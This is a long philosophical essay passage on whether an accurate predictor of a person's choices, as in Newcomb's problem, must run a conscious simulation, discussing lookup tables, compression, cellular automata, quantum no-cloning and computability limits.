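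This is why an R of 0.9999 seems to him to require a simulation, which would be conscious if functionalism is true. While the friend is in the examination room, the predictor measures their brain and body in great detail. It then runs a simulation faster than real time and fills the closed box according to what the simulated friend does. The simulation must include the room and everything in it.

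Even if categories can't reach 0.9999, some method other than simulation might. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal acknowledges this possible objection but says that anyone who raises it should give at least a hint of how the method would work. That is a reasonable request, but the lack of suggestions doesn't prove that no such method exists.

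Aaronson makes the bolder argument that people can base a choice on anything at all. He calls the choice of boxes "you-complete", after the computer science term for a problem whose solution would be enough to solve every other problem in its class. But each particular trick for choosing may be easy to predict. If the friend decides to take one box when the digits of their phone number add up to an even number, the predictor only has to add up the digits. The hard part is foreseeing which trick the friend will think of.

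*Omega lies*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes examples of predictions that don't require a simulation. One contributor pointed out that a person can tell that a cannonball flying east will land to the east without modelling its flight in detail. Another observed that a novice who plays chess against a grandmaster can be almost certain of the result, and that knowing less about chess makes the novice more predictable. If all humans took one box, a predictor would only need to know that the chooser was human.

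The main reply in that discussion was that these examples tolerate errors or involve outcomes that few details affect. As the permitted error shrinks, the predictor has to model everything that could change the outcome, if only in compressed form. But compression might remove whatever makes the original conscious. One can sometimes prove what a program will output without running it, and nobody has shown that human decisions never allow a similar shortcut.

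Shortcuts would be most useful for people who have already made up their minds. Suppose nine participants in ten have a settled view of Newcomb's problem, and the predictor is always right about them. To be right about 99.99% of all participants, it still has to be right about 99.9% of the undecided ones. Neal's examples, a stray memory and a broken pencil lead, are about the undecided participants.

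Much of what tips a wavering person's decision happens outside their awareness. Whether a pencil lead snaps depends on the graphite and the pressure of the hand, and people don't usually experience the search that brings a memory to mind. A predictor could calculate whether the lead snaps and which memory comes up without simulating any process that is conscious in the friend. It would then have to work out how the friend responds to the memory. If they remember an uncle who gambled away his savings, they might feel greedy for wanting both boxes, or they might decide to take the certain $1,000. A statistical rule about how the friend reacts to such reminders might be right 99% of the time. If the decision depended on ten such steps and any mistake spoiled the prediction, the predictor would be right only about 90% of the time. To get 99.9% of decisions right, it would need to be about 99.99%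 accurate at each step.

That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because there are only two possible outcomes. The friend could think of a different uncle, or of no uncle at all, and still take one box. A predictor can get many such details wrong and still get the choice right, so a single choice should be easier to predict than a conversation. How much easier depends on how often small changes in a waverer's thoughts reverse the decision, which nobody has measured. Simulation is the most plausible method anyone has proposed for reaching 0.9999 with people who waver like this. A non-conscious method might also do it, so Neal's argument doesn't prove that a conscious simulation is necessary.

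### Simulating someone else

The predictor might not need to simulate the friend. It could study the structure of human brains and prove that any two people who share certain features, and whose measurements are close enough on certain scales, will make the same choice at least 99.99% of the time. The proof wouldn't show which choice they would make. The predictor would then simulate somebody else from the same class, say a woman called Anna, and predict that the friend will do what she does.

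The friend would then have no reason to suspect that they were inside the simulation, because they would know it simulated Anna. But if a simulated friend would have been conscious, the simulated Anna would be too, so the predictor would still have created a conscious being, though not a copy of the target. The method does reduce the number of beings the predictor has to create, since one simulated Anna could serve for every participant in her class.

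The predictor could avoid creating even one conscious being by using people who already exist. If the real Anna goes through the experiment first, the predictor can watch what she does and learn what the friend will probably do. Category prediction already works like this, using many people who each resemble the friend a little. For an R of 0.9999, the predictor would need to find someone so similar to the friend that the two almost never choose differently. That may be possible for people with settled views, but it looks hopeless for someone who is wavering and whose decision depends on a particular memory, because nobody else has that memory.

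### Accuracy and consciousness can come apart

Neal suspects that, for some people, even a conscious simulation would often choose differently from the original. A slight error in how strongly a memory affects the simulated person, or in when a thought occurs, could change the choice. The simulation could reason about the boxes as carefully as the friend does and still predict the friend's choice poorly.

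Errors made after a good simulation has finished can also lower accuracy. Neal imagines a careless assistant who sometimes fills the box wrongly. If the assistant reversed the prediction at random 30% of the time, R would drop to 0.7, but the simulated friend would have been just as conscious.

| How the predictor works | R | Does it create a conscious being, if functionalism is true? |
|---|---|---|
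| Two groups, in which 5% and 55% take one box | 0.77 | No |
| One small group that includes all the one-boxers | 0.94 | No |
| A faithful simulation of each participant | 0.9999 | Yes |
| The same simulation, with a careless assistant | 0.7 | Yes |
| A slightly inaccurate simulation of a waverer | Possibly not much better than chance | Yes |

A builder therefore can't avoid creating a conscious being just by accepting a low accuracy. A designer who stopped work on a simulation because it was right only 70% of the time might already have made and deleted many people. This is consistent with the claim that every predictor above some accuracy is conscious, since that claim allows for conscious predictors below that accuracy too.

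A predictor can also raise its accuracy by running more simulations, without improving any of them. Neal suggests that a predictor with imperfect measurements would add randomness to its simulations to represent what it doesn't know, run several, and go with the majority. Suppose each simulation has a 90% chance of matching the friend's choice, and their errors are independent. A majority of 13 would then be right about 99.99% of the time. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99.99% this way would create more conscious beings without making any of them more conscious. The improvement would be much smaller if the errors had a common cause, such as a neural connection the scanner had missed. No number of simulations could raise R above the noise ceiling.

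### What physics allows a predictor to copy

A simulation has to start from measurements of the friend's brain. If the world followed classical physics, the predictor could measure the position and velocity of every molecule as precisely as it liked, without disturbing the friend, and calculate what would happen next. Quantum physics rules this out. According to the no-cloning theorem, no procedure can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state.

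The simplest example is a qubit, a system that can be in state 0, state 1 or a combination of both. Suppose a machine copies 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine must turn an equal combination of 0 and 1 into an equal combination of 00 and 11. Measuring that pair always gives matching results. Two real copies would be independent, and their results would differ half the time, so the machine has failed to copy the combination. Measuring the original first doesn't help, because the measurement gives only a 0 or a 1, and the rest of the information is lost.

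Quantum teleportation can transfer an unknown state from one place to another, but it destroys the original. A predictor that used it on the whole friend would move them instead of predicting them.

The theorem limits the prediction of human choices only if those choices depend on quantum details. Aaronson, like Neal, considers it an open empirical question whether they do. Nobody can tell when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can calculate the odds very precisely. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* explores a deeper kind of unpredictability, in which brains amplify quantum states left over from the early universe and no outside observer could calculate even the odds. Aaronson is sceptical of this idea, but if it were true, the noise ceiling on some choices would have no definite value.

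These obstacles lower the noise ceiling for every predictor, because a statistical formula and a conscious simulation work from the same measurements. The no-cloning theorem therefore can't explain why a conscious predictor would do better than a non-conscious one. It may even prevent any predictor from reaching R = 0.9999 for some people, in which case it makes no difference whether that accuracy would require consciousness.

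The theorem also doesn't prevent a predictor from creating someone. It rules out an exact copy of the friend's quantum state, but a simulation doesn't have to be exact to be a person. The friend would still be conscious if a few of their memories were different, and on a functionalist view, a simulation of them with a few mistakes would be conscious too.

### Being the simulation

The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1979 that the best way to predict his choice would be to make a replica of him and see what the replica did. Neal finds it strange that Lewis showed no sign of noticing the implication that the person wondering which boxes to take might be the replica. Neal wrote a paper on this possibility in the 1980s, but the journal *Mind* rejected it. Aaronson came up with the idea independently around 2002 and described it in a blog post in November 2005. Neal published his version in 2006,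 in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*.

Suppose the friend knows that the predictor has run one conscious simulation of them. The simulated friend has the same thoughts and sees the same room, so neither can tell which they are, and each should put the chance of being the simulation at one half. If they are the real friend, taking one box costs them $1,000. If they are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the real friend's closed box. The expected gain from taking one box is ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000, or $499,500. Under causal decision theory, the friend should therefore take one box, as they already should under evidential decision theory.

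The $499,500 doesn't depend on R. A causal decision theorist's choice depends on the chance of being the simulation, not on how often simulations are right. If the predictor only sorts people into categories, the friend can be sure they aren't a row in its table, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 as before. The friend's best choice can therefore differ between two equally accurate predictors if only one contains a conscious being like them.

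The calculation also assumes that the simulated friend wants the real friend to have the money. Neal thinks they would, since the two have nearly identical thoughts and neither can be sure which one they are. A simulated friend who didn't care might as well choose as if they were real, and causal decision theory would again recommend taking both boxes. The simulated friend might also want the simulation to continue, and the predictor will presumably end it once it has its answer. One contributor to *Omega lies* suggests that a person who suspected this would try to keep the predictor from getting that answer.

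The opening post in that discussion points out that the predictor also has to deceive the simulated friend by telling them it has already decided, when it is waiting to see what they do. If the friend is conscious, the predictor is lying to someone whose existence it is about to end.

Another contributor asks what should count as a copy of the person choosing. A detailed simulation seems to count and a bare prediction doesn't, but it is unclear whether an imprecise or encrypted simulation would. The friend can't put the chance of being the simulation at one half without settling such cases. Neal's calculation avoids this problem by assuming a simulation so good that the person inside can't tell the difference.

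Some philosophers believe that a simulation could be a zombie, a being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experiences. Neal writes in a footnote that if the friend knows they aren't a zombie, they know they aren't the simulation. He thinks they should then treat the prediction as if it came from categories and take both boxes. He doesn't argue for this in detail. But the zombie would reason the same way, say that it was obviously conscious and take both boxes. The predictor would therefore leave the closed box empty, and the real friend would get only $1,000.

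If a zombie simulation with an R of 0.9999 is possible, high accuracy doesn't require consciousness, even if Neal is right that high accuracy requires simulating every thought.

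## A table that lists every response in advance

A predictor that simulates the friend from the café has to work out what they will do. With enough storage, a predictor could instead keep a list of everything that might happen to the friend, with the friend's response to each event, and look up the response when someone wanted a prediction. Programmers call such a list a lookup table.

The philosopher Ned Block describes a machine of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It could pass a Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the test lasts an hour, the number of possible conversations is finite, because people can type only so much in that time. Programmers go through all of them and keep the ones in which one side's replies make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored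 conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that conversation. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can continue like this for the whole hour, whatever the judge types.

Block was writing about intelligence, not consciousness, and any sensible reply was enough for his purpose. To predict the friend, a table needs the friend's own replies. Block allows for this, since the programmers could use a psychological or physiological theory of one person, his imaginary Aunt Bertha, to work out exactly what she would say. He also argues that the method isn't limited to typing. If everything that reaches a person's senses were rounded off, finely enough to make no difference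 to their behaviour, only finitely many sequences of sights and sounds could occur in an hour.

A table could start from the friend's state as they sit down to lunch and list their most likely next action for every possible history from then on. The entry for "What is it like to be you?" would include the laugh, the pause and the words. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the computer scientist Drew McDermott points out that the entries also need timings. In his example, Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

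This table reaches the noise ceiling because it always names the most likely action. If looking up an entry isn't conscious, the table reaches that ceiling without any consciousness at the time of use. This would refute a hard limit for any finite horizon, however large the table has to be. Limiting the horizon is a minor restriction because people don't live forever.

Few people think that looking up an entry in a table is a conscious process. In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that he can't recall anyone claiming it is, though one commenter had no problem with the idea. The machine matches the history so far to an entry and reads out the response listed there. Nothing in it models itself or forms beliefs about its own beliefs.

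The table can be accurate even for a friend who likes to prove predictions wrong. *Completeness of simulations*, a discussion on LessWrong, considers an entry for the case in which somebody tells the subject what the table predicts. If the friend always does the opposite, the entry for being told "you will order soup" might be "orders salad". That entry is correct, even though the friend was told something false.

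### How large the table would be

English is much more predictable than a random string of letters. Mahoney cites experiments by Shannon (1951) and by Cover and King (1978), who had people predict the characters of a text and concluded that English narrative contains at most 1.3 bits of information per character. At about one bit per character, each additional character doubles the number of likely histories. A conversation of 10,000 characters, about ten minutes of talk, has about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ likely histories, or about 10³⁰¹⁰. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table with one entry per atom would be full after about 266 characters, or two or three sentences.

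Doubling the storage lets the table cover only one more character. In 2011, Aaronson cited a cosmological limit of roughly 10¹²² bits on any observable process. At one bit per entry, a table of that size would cover 405 characters.

The estimate of 10³⁰¹⁰ leaves out unlikely conversations. A table covering every string of 10,000 letters, digits, spaces and punctuation marks would need about 10¹⁹⁷⁷⁷ entries. The table can be smaller if the friend's replies depend only on their starting state and on what the other person says, because it then doesn't have to list alternative replies from the friend. McDermott leaves the machine's own replies out of his index for this reason. If each speaker contributes half of the 10,000 characters, about 10¹⁵⁰⁵ entries would be enough, and the entries would outnumber the atoms after 532 characters instead of 266.

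Other estimates vary with their assumptions about what people can say. Block considers a figure of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations for an hour-long test. *GAZP vs. GLUT* gives 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries for twenty remarks of ten words each, using a vocabulary of only 850 words. McDermott allows the judge messages of up to 500 characters, made mostly of common words, and gets more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ entries for fifty exchanges.

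A large table would also be slow. Doubling the radius of a spherical store multiplies its volume by eight, enough for three more bits of conversation, but also doubles the time signals take to cross it. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber takes this delay into account in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). He reports in his blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that a machine that had memorised its replies could pass a test lasting no more than a few seconds.

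Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. If matter were infinitely divisible, the whole table might fit into a space the size of a human head. This is a good answer to someone who believes in a hard limit, but not to someone who believes in a resource-bound limit, which concerns only the memory and time physically available.

The size of the table rules out only one non-conscious method, so it doesn't prove that a resource-bound limit exists. Other methods may need far less space. Aaronson discusses a related speculation that any program able to pass a Turing test would need resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. He knew of no compelling evidence for it and saw little hope of proving it, since mathematicians couldn't prove much better-defined conjectures about the difficulty of computations. A resource-bound limit would be even harder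 to prove, because the proof would have to apply only to non-conscious programs, and nobody has a mathematical definition of those.

### Whether compressing the table would produce a mind

Much of the table is repetitive. In one of McDermott's examples, the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine to recall the name. A full table needs separate branches for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name, whereas a program could use a single branch and store the name. Block suggests other ways to shrink the table, such as limiting the machine's vocabulary or having it imitate an Aunt Bertha who rambles on without listening. McDermott objects that such tricks barely reduce the table's size, and that anyone who wanted to make it practical would have to solve the difficult problems of AI research. One contributor to *Completeness of simulations* suggests that a program that simulates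 a person is itself a highly compressed table.

Most tables can't be compressed much. There are 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill in a table with 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ yes-or-no entries, and far too few short programs exist to produce more than a tiny fraction of them. The friend's table is an exception, because a conscious brain small enough to fit inside a skull produces every response in the table. The question is whether every other compact source of those responses would have to be conscious too.

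Aaronson describes an argument that it would. The philosopher John Searle claimed that a program could pass a Turing test without understanding anything. Critics replied that he was encouraging people to imagine something as simple as a giant table. A compact program that conversed as well as a person would need abstract concepts, an ability to learn and reason, and much else that we expect of a mind. On this view, the table isn't sentient, but a small program with exactly the same outputs is, because it is small. Aaronson finds the idea extremely interesting but takes no position on it. In a similar, practical proposal, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024) suggests limiting a machine taking the Turing test to roughly human memory capacity, so that it can't pass by reciting stored answers.

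The critics are right that a compact program has to exploit regularities in the friend's behaviour, but that doesn't mean exploiting them takes a conscious process. A multiplication table for the numbers 1 to 100 has 10,000 entries, and a few lines of code can replace it without creating a mind. The household AI's list of 500 numbers is a more relevant example, which would compress the friend's self-reports about which experiences are alike.

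Inferring a mind from compression requires the further premise that any compact program with the friend's responses must also have whatever internal organisation makes the friend conscious. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) examines a similar premise about intelligence, that an agent is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. He argues that Block's table is not a counterexample, but allows that some other argument might defeat the premise. A version for consciousness would need more support, because a program could presumably reason well about the friend without feeling anything.

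Even if compressing the table did produce consciousness at some point, that point would be set by size rather than accuracy, because every version, from the full table to the smallest program, gives the same answers.

To find a limit on accuracy, we have to fix the amount of storage and ask how well a non-conscious predictor could do with it. For example, a table with 10⁸⁰ entries could cover the last 266 characters of a conversation and ignore everything earlier. It might do well when the friend was responding to the last couple of sentences, and badly when they returned to something from the start of lunch. The loss of accuracy would depend on how often the friend did that, so nothing about the method suggests a sudden drop.

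### Where the entries come from

Yudkowsky thinks the obvious way to fill in the table is to take a computational description of a person's brain and run it on every possible input. If functionalism is true, that would create an immense number of conscious beings. He adds that because most possible inputs are chaotic, the great majority of these people would go mad, and some would be in extreme pain.

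A single simulation of the friend over lunch would create one conscious being. Filling in the table for a 10,000-character conversation by simulation would mean running about 10³⁰¹⁰ versions of the lunch. A builder who chose the table to avoid creating anyone would therefore create far more conscious beings than the single simulation would.

Yudkowsky compares the table to a mobile phone, which can produce a speech about consciousness only because a conscious person is on the line. Block similarly compares it to a two-way radio, but notes that the person at the other end of a radio has to hear the question, whereas the programmers have finished their work before the judge types anything. In both comparisons, the device has no mind and the words come from somewhere else. For the friend's table, they might come from the friend. Yudkowsky's argument therefore makes it likely that consciousness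 played a part in the table's history, but it doesn't show that anybody had to create a second conscious being.

The consciousness involved in making the table is separate from any involved in using it. If a builder runs conscious simulations to predict the friend, those simulations are part of making the prediction, so the predictor doesn't count as non-conscious. If somebody else filled in the table long ago for another purpose, consulting it today doesn't create another conscious being.

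Recordings of the real friend couldn't supply all the entries, because the friend can live through only one history from a given starting point. Actors could imagine the rest. McDermott pictures a team in which each actor prepares a reply to one possible message. About 10³⁶⁷ actors could stay one exchange ahead of the judge. Larger teams could stay two or three exchanges ahead, and eventually a team could record a reply to everything that might come up in an hour. As the teams grow, he sees no stage at which the judge stops talking to the actors and starts talking to a machine. The actors' guesses would also be only as good as their knowledge of the friend. A non-conscious method of calculating the friend's responses would avoid these problems, but anyone who had one could use it directly instead of making a table.

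The remaining possibility is that a random process fills in the table and every entry happens to be right. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ yes-or-no entries, the odds against this are 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to one, but it is possible. Yudkowsky first objects that if somebody deliberately picked the right table out of a huge collection, whatever guided the choice was probably conscious. He adds that if a philosopher simply stipulates a lucky draw, the philosopher has picked the table. Yudkowsky eventually accepts that a table produced by pure chance wouldn't be conscious. Block thinks such a table would be just as unintelligent as one that people wrote, because its processing would be just as simple.

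The lucky table is the clearest counterexample to a hard limit. It reaches the noise ceiling, and neither making it nor using it involves a conscious being. A defender of the limit could object that the table isn't really a predictor, since nobody would have reason to trust it. The physicist Roger Penrose, whom Aaronson quotes, dismisses a similar example from mathematics because the odds against success by chance are enormous. Aaronson replies that Penrose has stopped asking what a machine can do and started asking what goes on inside it. Demanding a reliable way to find the right entries seems reasonable, but it changes the claim to one about methods, namely that no non-conscious method can work out what the friend will do. The mere possibility of a table doesn't settle whether that is true.

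### McDermott's defence of the table

McDermott describes a way to produce the table without actors or luck, and he uses it to argue that the table might have a mind. He assumes that some program could model everything about Aunt Bertha's mind, setting aside whether it could capture what her experiences feel like. The program runs a loop in which it reads a message, works out a reply and updates its beliefs.

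Compilers, the programs that translate and speed up other programs, often rewrite loops without changing what they do. McDermott imagines a compiler that writes a separate branch for each of the 10³⁶⁷ possible first messages. Within a branch the message is fixed, so the compiler can calculate the reply in advance and replace the calculation with an instruction to print it. It does the same for each later message until the hour is up. The result is a huge tree of messages and stored replies, equivalent to Block's table. Each change preserves the program's behaviour, and McDermott finds no plausible point at which the program would lose its mental states. He concludes that anyone who credits the original program with beliefs and intelligence should credit the table with them too.

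This doesn't follow, because a series of small changes can remove something gradually. The thinking seems to happen while the table is being compiled, since calculating the model's reply in advance is the same as running the model once every input is fixed. The compiler has to run Aunt Bertha's reactions to 10³⁶⁷ different messages in the first round alone, though McDermott calls this work mindless. Each branch loses its thinking when a stored reply replaces a calculation. If the model is conscious when it runs, the conscious beings exist while the compiler is working, as they do in Yudkowsky's version.

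McDermott is more convincing when he argues that the table seems stupid because people picture a clerk who looks up answers without understanding them, which compares one part of the machine with a whole person. He also points out that any computer that runs for a limited time passes through a finite number of states, which one could draw as a tree of inputs and replies. The tree would look the same whether the computer reasoned or read from a list, and one could draw a similar tree for the friend. The case against a hard limit therefore has to rely on a physical store of ready-made replies, because being able to list a system's responses doesn't show whether it is conscious.

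### Must a working table be conscious?

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel uses tables to argue that current language models aren't conscious. Scientists test a theory of consciousness by comparing what it predicts from a system's internal workings with what they infer from its behaviour. In principle, one could replace a language model with something that gives the same outputs but works differently inside, such as a table. Hoel argues that no testable, informative theory could count the table as conscious, and that language models are too close to such substitutes for such a theory to treat them differently.

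In June 2026 the blogger Julian replied that nobody could build the table (*Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*). The language model Pythia-12B, which is small by current standards, takes up about 40 gigabytes. A table of its outputs for every possible input would take up 1.8 × 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes. Data centres covering every planet in the galaxy would be too small by a factor of about 10⁹⁵⁹⁹. A table that can't exist produces no behaviour, so Julian thinks there is nothing to compare with the language model's behaviour. Anyone who observes such behaviour can infer that some non-trivial internal structure is producing it.

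Hoel answered below the essay that a substitute doesn't have to be buildable. He argued that if physicists could describe a machine that would disprove general relativity, they wouldn't dismiss it because it was too big to make. He added that his argument also uses other substitutes, and tables are just the easiest to think about.

Hoel and Julian are each right about a different limit on predicting conscious beings. Hoel's reply applies to a hard limit, which even an unbuildable table can refute. Julian's calculation matters for a resource-bound limit, because it shows that no real predictor could use such a table for a long conversation. But the essay's title claims more than its argument supports. Julian shows that a system with these outputs must have internal structure, but a weather forecasting program has internal structure too. To conclude that the system is conscious, Julian would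 need the same extra premise as people who think compression produces a mind.

Shieber's work on the Turing test shows how an observer could support Julian's inference in practice. Suppose a judge draws 1,000 inputs at random from all possible inputs, and a machine responds correctly to at least three quarters of them. If the machine could handle fewer than half of all possible inputs, the chance of this result would be only about 1 in 10²⁷. A table the size of the universe would contain almost none of the possible histories of a long conversation, so a machine that did this well would have to be computing its answers. The test wouldn't show whether it did so with a few thousand numbers or with a complete simulation of a person.

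## Programs whose results can be known without running them

A machine that has to compute its answers can compute them differently from the original. In a LessWrong discussion of Newcomb's problem, one contributor illustrated this with a short program. It puts a number through 999,000 rounds of arithmetic, then returns 42 whatever the number has become. Anyone who reads the last line can predict the result without doing the arithmetic, and would be right even if they had misread the arithmetic.

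Another contributor replied that whoever predicts the result still carries out "return 42" or something equivalent. This is true, but the predictor skips all 999,000 rounds. If a long train of thought never affects what the friend from the café does, a predictor can likewise skip it, along with any experience it involves.

### A program with no known shortcut

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change colour step by step according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, which Stephen Wolfram began to study systematically in the early 1980s, a rule turns one row of black and white cells into the next. The website Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30* explains one of the 256 possible rules. To colour a new cell, look at the cell directly above it and the one above and to the right. If either is black, the new cell gets the opposite colour to the cell above and to the left. If both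 are white, it gets the same colour as that cell. Starting from one black cell, with 1 for black and 0 for white, the first five rows are:

```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

The left edge is easy to predict. The rule makes every row from the third onwards start with 110, so anyone can name the first three cells of the billionth row. The middle column is much harder. It starts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and then looks like a series of coin tosses, and nobody has proved whether it ever repeats. Computing its millionth cell directly from the rule requires computing about 500 billion cells above it.

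Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to simulate it in nearly full detail. He strongly suspects that human brains are like this, and thinks that's why people seem to have free will (quoted in Krumm and Müller, 2021, *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*). He didn't define the idea exactly, but Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, propose a definition under which, roughly, every efficient way of working out the nth state has to go through all the earlier states. They prove that no method can compute the nth state of such a process faster than simulating it. But as Krumm and Müller point out, it isn't clear how many processes meet the definition.

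### Skipping steps with stored patterns

Some programs repeat in a cycle, so a predictor can skip ahead. The Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid, where each cell has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. If the only live cells are three in a horizontal line, the two at the ends die because each has only one live neighbour. The middle cell survives, and the cells directly above and below it come alive because each has three. The line is now vertical. The next step makes it horizontal again, so it will be horizontal after any even number of steps, such as a million.

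Hashlife, a method that Bill Gosper published in 1984, exploits repetition on a much larger scale. A cell can affect only its immediate neighbours in one step, so an 8 × 8 block determines what its central 4 × 4 cells will be two steps later. Hashlife works this out once, stores the answer, and reuses it whenever the same block appears again, anywhere on the grid. It also combines the answers for small blocks into answers for larger ones, so it can work out the central 8 × 8 cells of a 16 × 16 block four steps later. Doubling the block's width doubles the number of steps, so a block about four million cells wide is enough to work out its centre about a million steps ahead. The result is exact, even though Hashlife never lays out the whole grid for most of the steps in between. On a disordered grid, where few blocks recur, it saves very little computation.

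A predictor could treat the friend's habits of thought in a similar way. If the friend goes through the same three considerations every time they decide whether to take an umbrella, the predictor could work through them once, store the outcome and look it up after that. If working through them created an experience the first time, looking up the outcome presumably wouldn't create it again. The amount of experience the predictor created would then depend on how many new thoughts the friend had, because the predictor would have little to reuse for a question the friend had never considered.

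### Which of these a person resembles

In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the physicist Seth Lloyd recalls that when he and his wife went to lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew he would. To her, he was much like the program that returns 42. But Lloyd's deliberation would have mattered if the kitchen had run out of chile rellenos, whereas the program returns 42 whatever happens in the loop.

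Krumm and Müller imagine a man who is harder to predict: John Smith, an emotional cook who can make thousands of different breakfasts. On some mornings he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. On others he remembers his travels in Vietnam and makes pho. From his habits alone, one could be fairly sure that he would cook something, but a guess at the dish would usually be wrong.

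A train of thought, like Rule 30, can be easy to predict in some respects and hard in others. When someone asks the friend "What is it like to be you?", the opening laugh is easy to predict, like the left edge of the pattern. The exact words may be hard to predict, like the middle column, but nobody has shown that they are.

In another LessWrong discussion, one contributor compared predicting a decision to predicting that water on a fire will boil, which nobody does by following 10²³ molecules (about three grams of water). Prediction works here because boiling depends on averages. If the molecules' energies vary independently, chance changes their average by only a few parts in a trillion. Exactly where the first bubble will form is harder to predict because it depends on small details. Krumm and Müller give a similar example, a gas planet whose orbit astronomers can calculate without considering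 its gas molecules.

Another contributor objected that a person might base a decision on one particular memory, or on physics experiments done around the room to make the decision harder to predict. A third thought such cases would be unusual. People tend to find one answer to puzzles like Newcomb's problem obvious, which suggests that the answer comes from lasting features of their personality and experience.

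Both may be right, but about different people. Someone with a settled view is predictable, like the water, whereas John's breakfast depends on which memory comes up.

### What the theorems rule out

The time hierarchy theorem, a result in computer science, limits how quickly one method can predict every program. Lloyd applies its proof to programs that answer yes or no within a time limit. If a general method could predict the answer of any such program, on any input, within the same limit, somebody could use it to write a contrary program. This program would take the description of any program, use the method to predict what that program would answer if given its own description, and then give the opposite answer. When given its own description, the contrary program would therefore answer the opposite of what the method predicts. So the method must be wrong or too slow in at least one case.

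The proof needs only one hard case, so the theorem doesn't rule out predicting a particular program quickly, such as one that returns 42. A faster machine can also predict a slower person. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson notes that Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob to predict him. He compares this to a program that takes n^2.0001 steps and can simulate any program that takes n² steps. If n is a million and we ignore constant factors, it needs only about 0.14% more steps. Suppose Bob takes ten seconds to decide, and Alice's machine needs three times as many steps but performs thirty times as many per second. It will finish in one second. Alice can prove to Bob that she knew his choice by sealing her prediction in an envelope for him to open after he decides.

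The theorem limits the speed of conscious and non-conscious programs alike, so it gives no reason to think that a conscious predictor could be more accurate than a non-conscious one with the same resources. Unproved assumptions about which problems are hard are also weak support for the claim that no shortcut exists, because someone may yet find one.

Two of Lloyd's results limit any general method for predicting others' decisions. Such a method can't always tell whether a decision-maker will reach a decision at all, and if there is a time limit, it must sometimes take longer than the decision-maker does. His other two results apply to a decision-maker that can simulate any program, including itself. It can't answer every question about its own future decisions, and with limited time, simulating itself takes longer than deciding.

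Lloyd goes further when he writes that predicting people's decisions takes, on average, at least as much computing as making them. His proofs don't support this, because they show only that a general method must sometimes be slow. Particular decisions can still be easy to predict, as Lloyd's choice of lunch seems to have been for his wife.

Lloyd also discusses methods that are allowed to make mistakes, which are more relevant to whether accuracy has a limit. Any such method must fail in some fraction of cases, but better methods can fail less and less often. If non-conscious methods for predicting people could keep improving like this up to the noise ceiling, there would be no hard limit on their accuracy below it.

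David Wolpert proves in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) that for every device that answers yes-or-no questions, there is some question it can't be certain to answer correctly, whatever the laws of physics are and however powerful the computer is. Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* gives the example of asking the device whether its answer to this very question will be something other than yes, where both yes and no would be wrong. This is a limit on self-prediction. Aaronson told the magazine that it had always seemed pretty obvious to him that being part of the universe limits what one can predict about it.

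Wolpert's second theorem is about two independent devices that predict each other. Suppose Bob has to say whether Alice will answer yes, and Alice has to say whether Bob will answer no. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so no matter how capable they are, they can't both be right.

One of them can still predict the other. Wolpert (2007) proves in *Physical limits of inference* that for any single fact about the universe, some possible device can infer it. The proof doesn't show that anyone could build the device, and his definition of inference counts even answers that are right by accident. Still, his theorems don't rule out a household AI that predicts the friend, as long as the friend doesn't also have to predict the AI.

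### Whether an exact predictor must contain a copy

Krumm and Müller propose a stronger link between prediction and copying. They imagine scanning John's apartment one evening, with John in it, and locking a computer in a safe to work out what he will have for breakfast. The computer might finish before dawn or long after he has eaten, but they argue that its speed doesn't affect whether John is the source of his decision. That depends on whether something in the computer corresponded to his thoughts about his wife. If it did, the computer contained another representation of John.

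They conjecture that any universal computer, one that can reproduce the output of every program, does so for most programs by some form of step-by-step simulation. This can't hold for all programs. One of their exceptions calculates an enormous prime number and then stops without printing anything, so a computer can reproduce its output without doing the calculation, much as a reader can skip the loop in the program that returns 42.

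It is also hard to define what counts as containing a simulation. The definition needs a rule for reading the original program's states from the computer's states. If the rule can be complicated, even a clock that only counts steps qualifies as a simulation of every program, because the rule itself can compute the program's states from the step count. If the rule has to be simple, it would miss a simulation on a computer that encrypts most of its memory. Krumm and Müller finally suggest that similar states of the original should correspond to similar states of the computer, but they don't find a rigorous definition of "similar", and they leave the conjecture unsettled.

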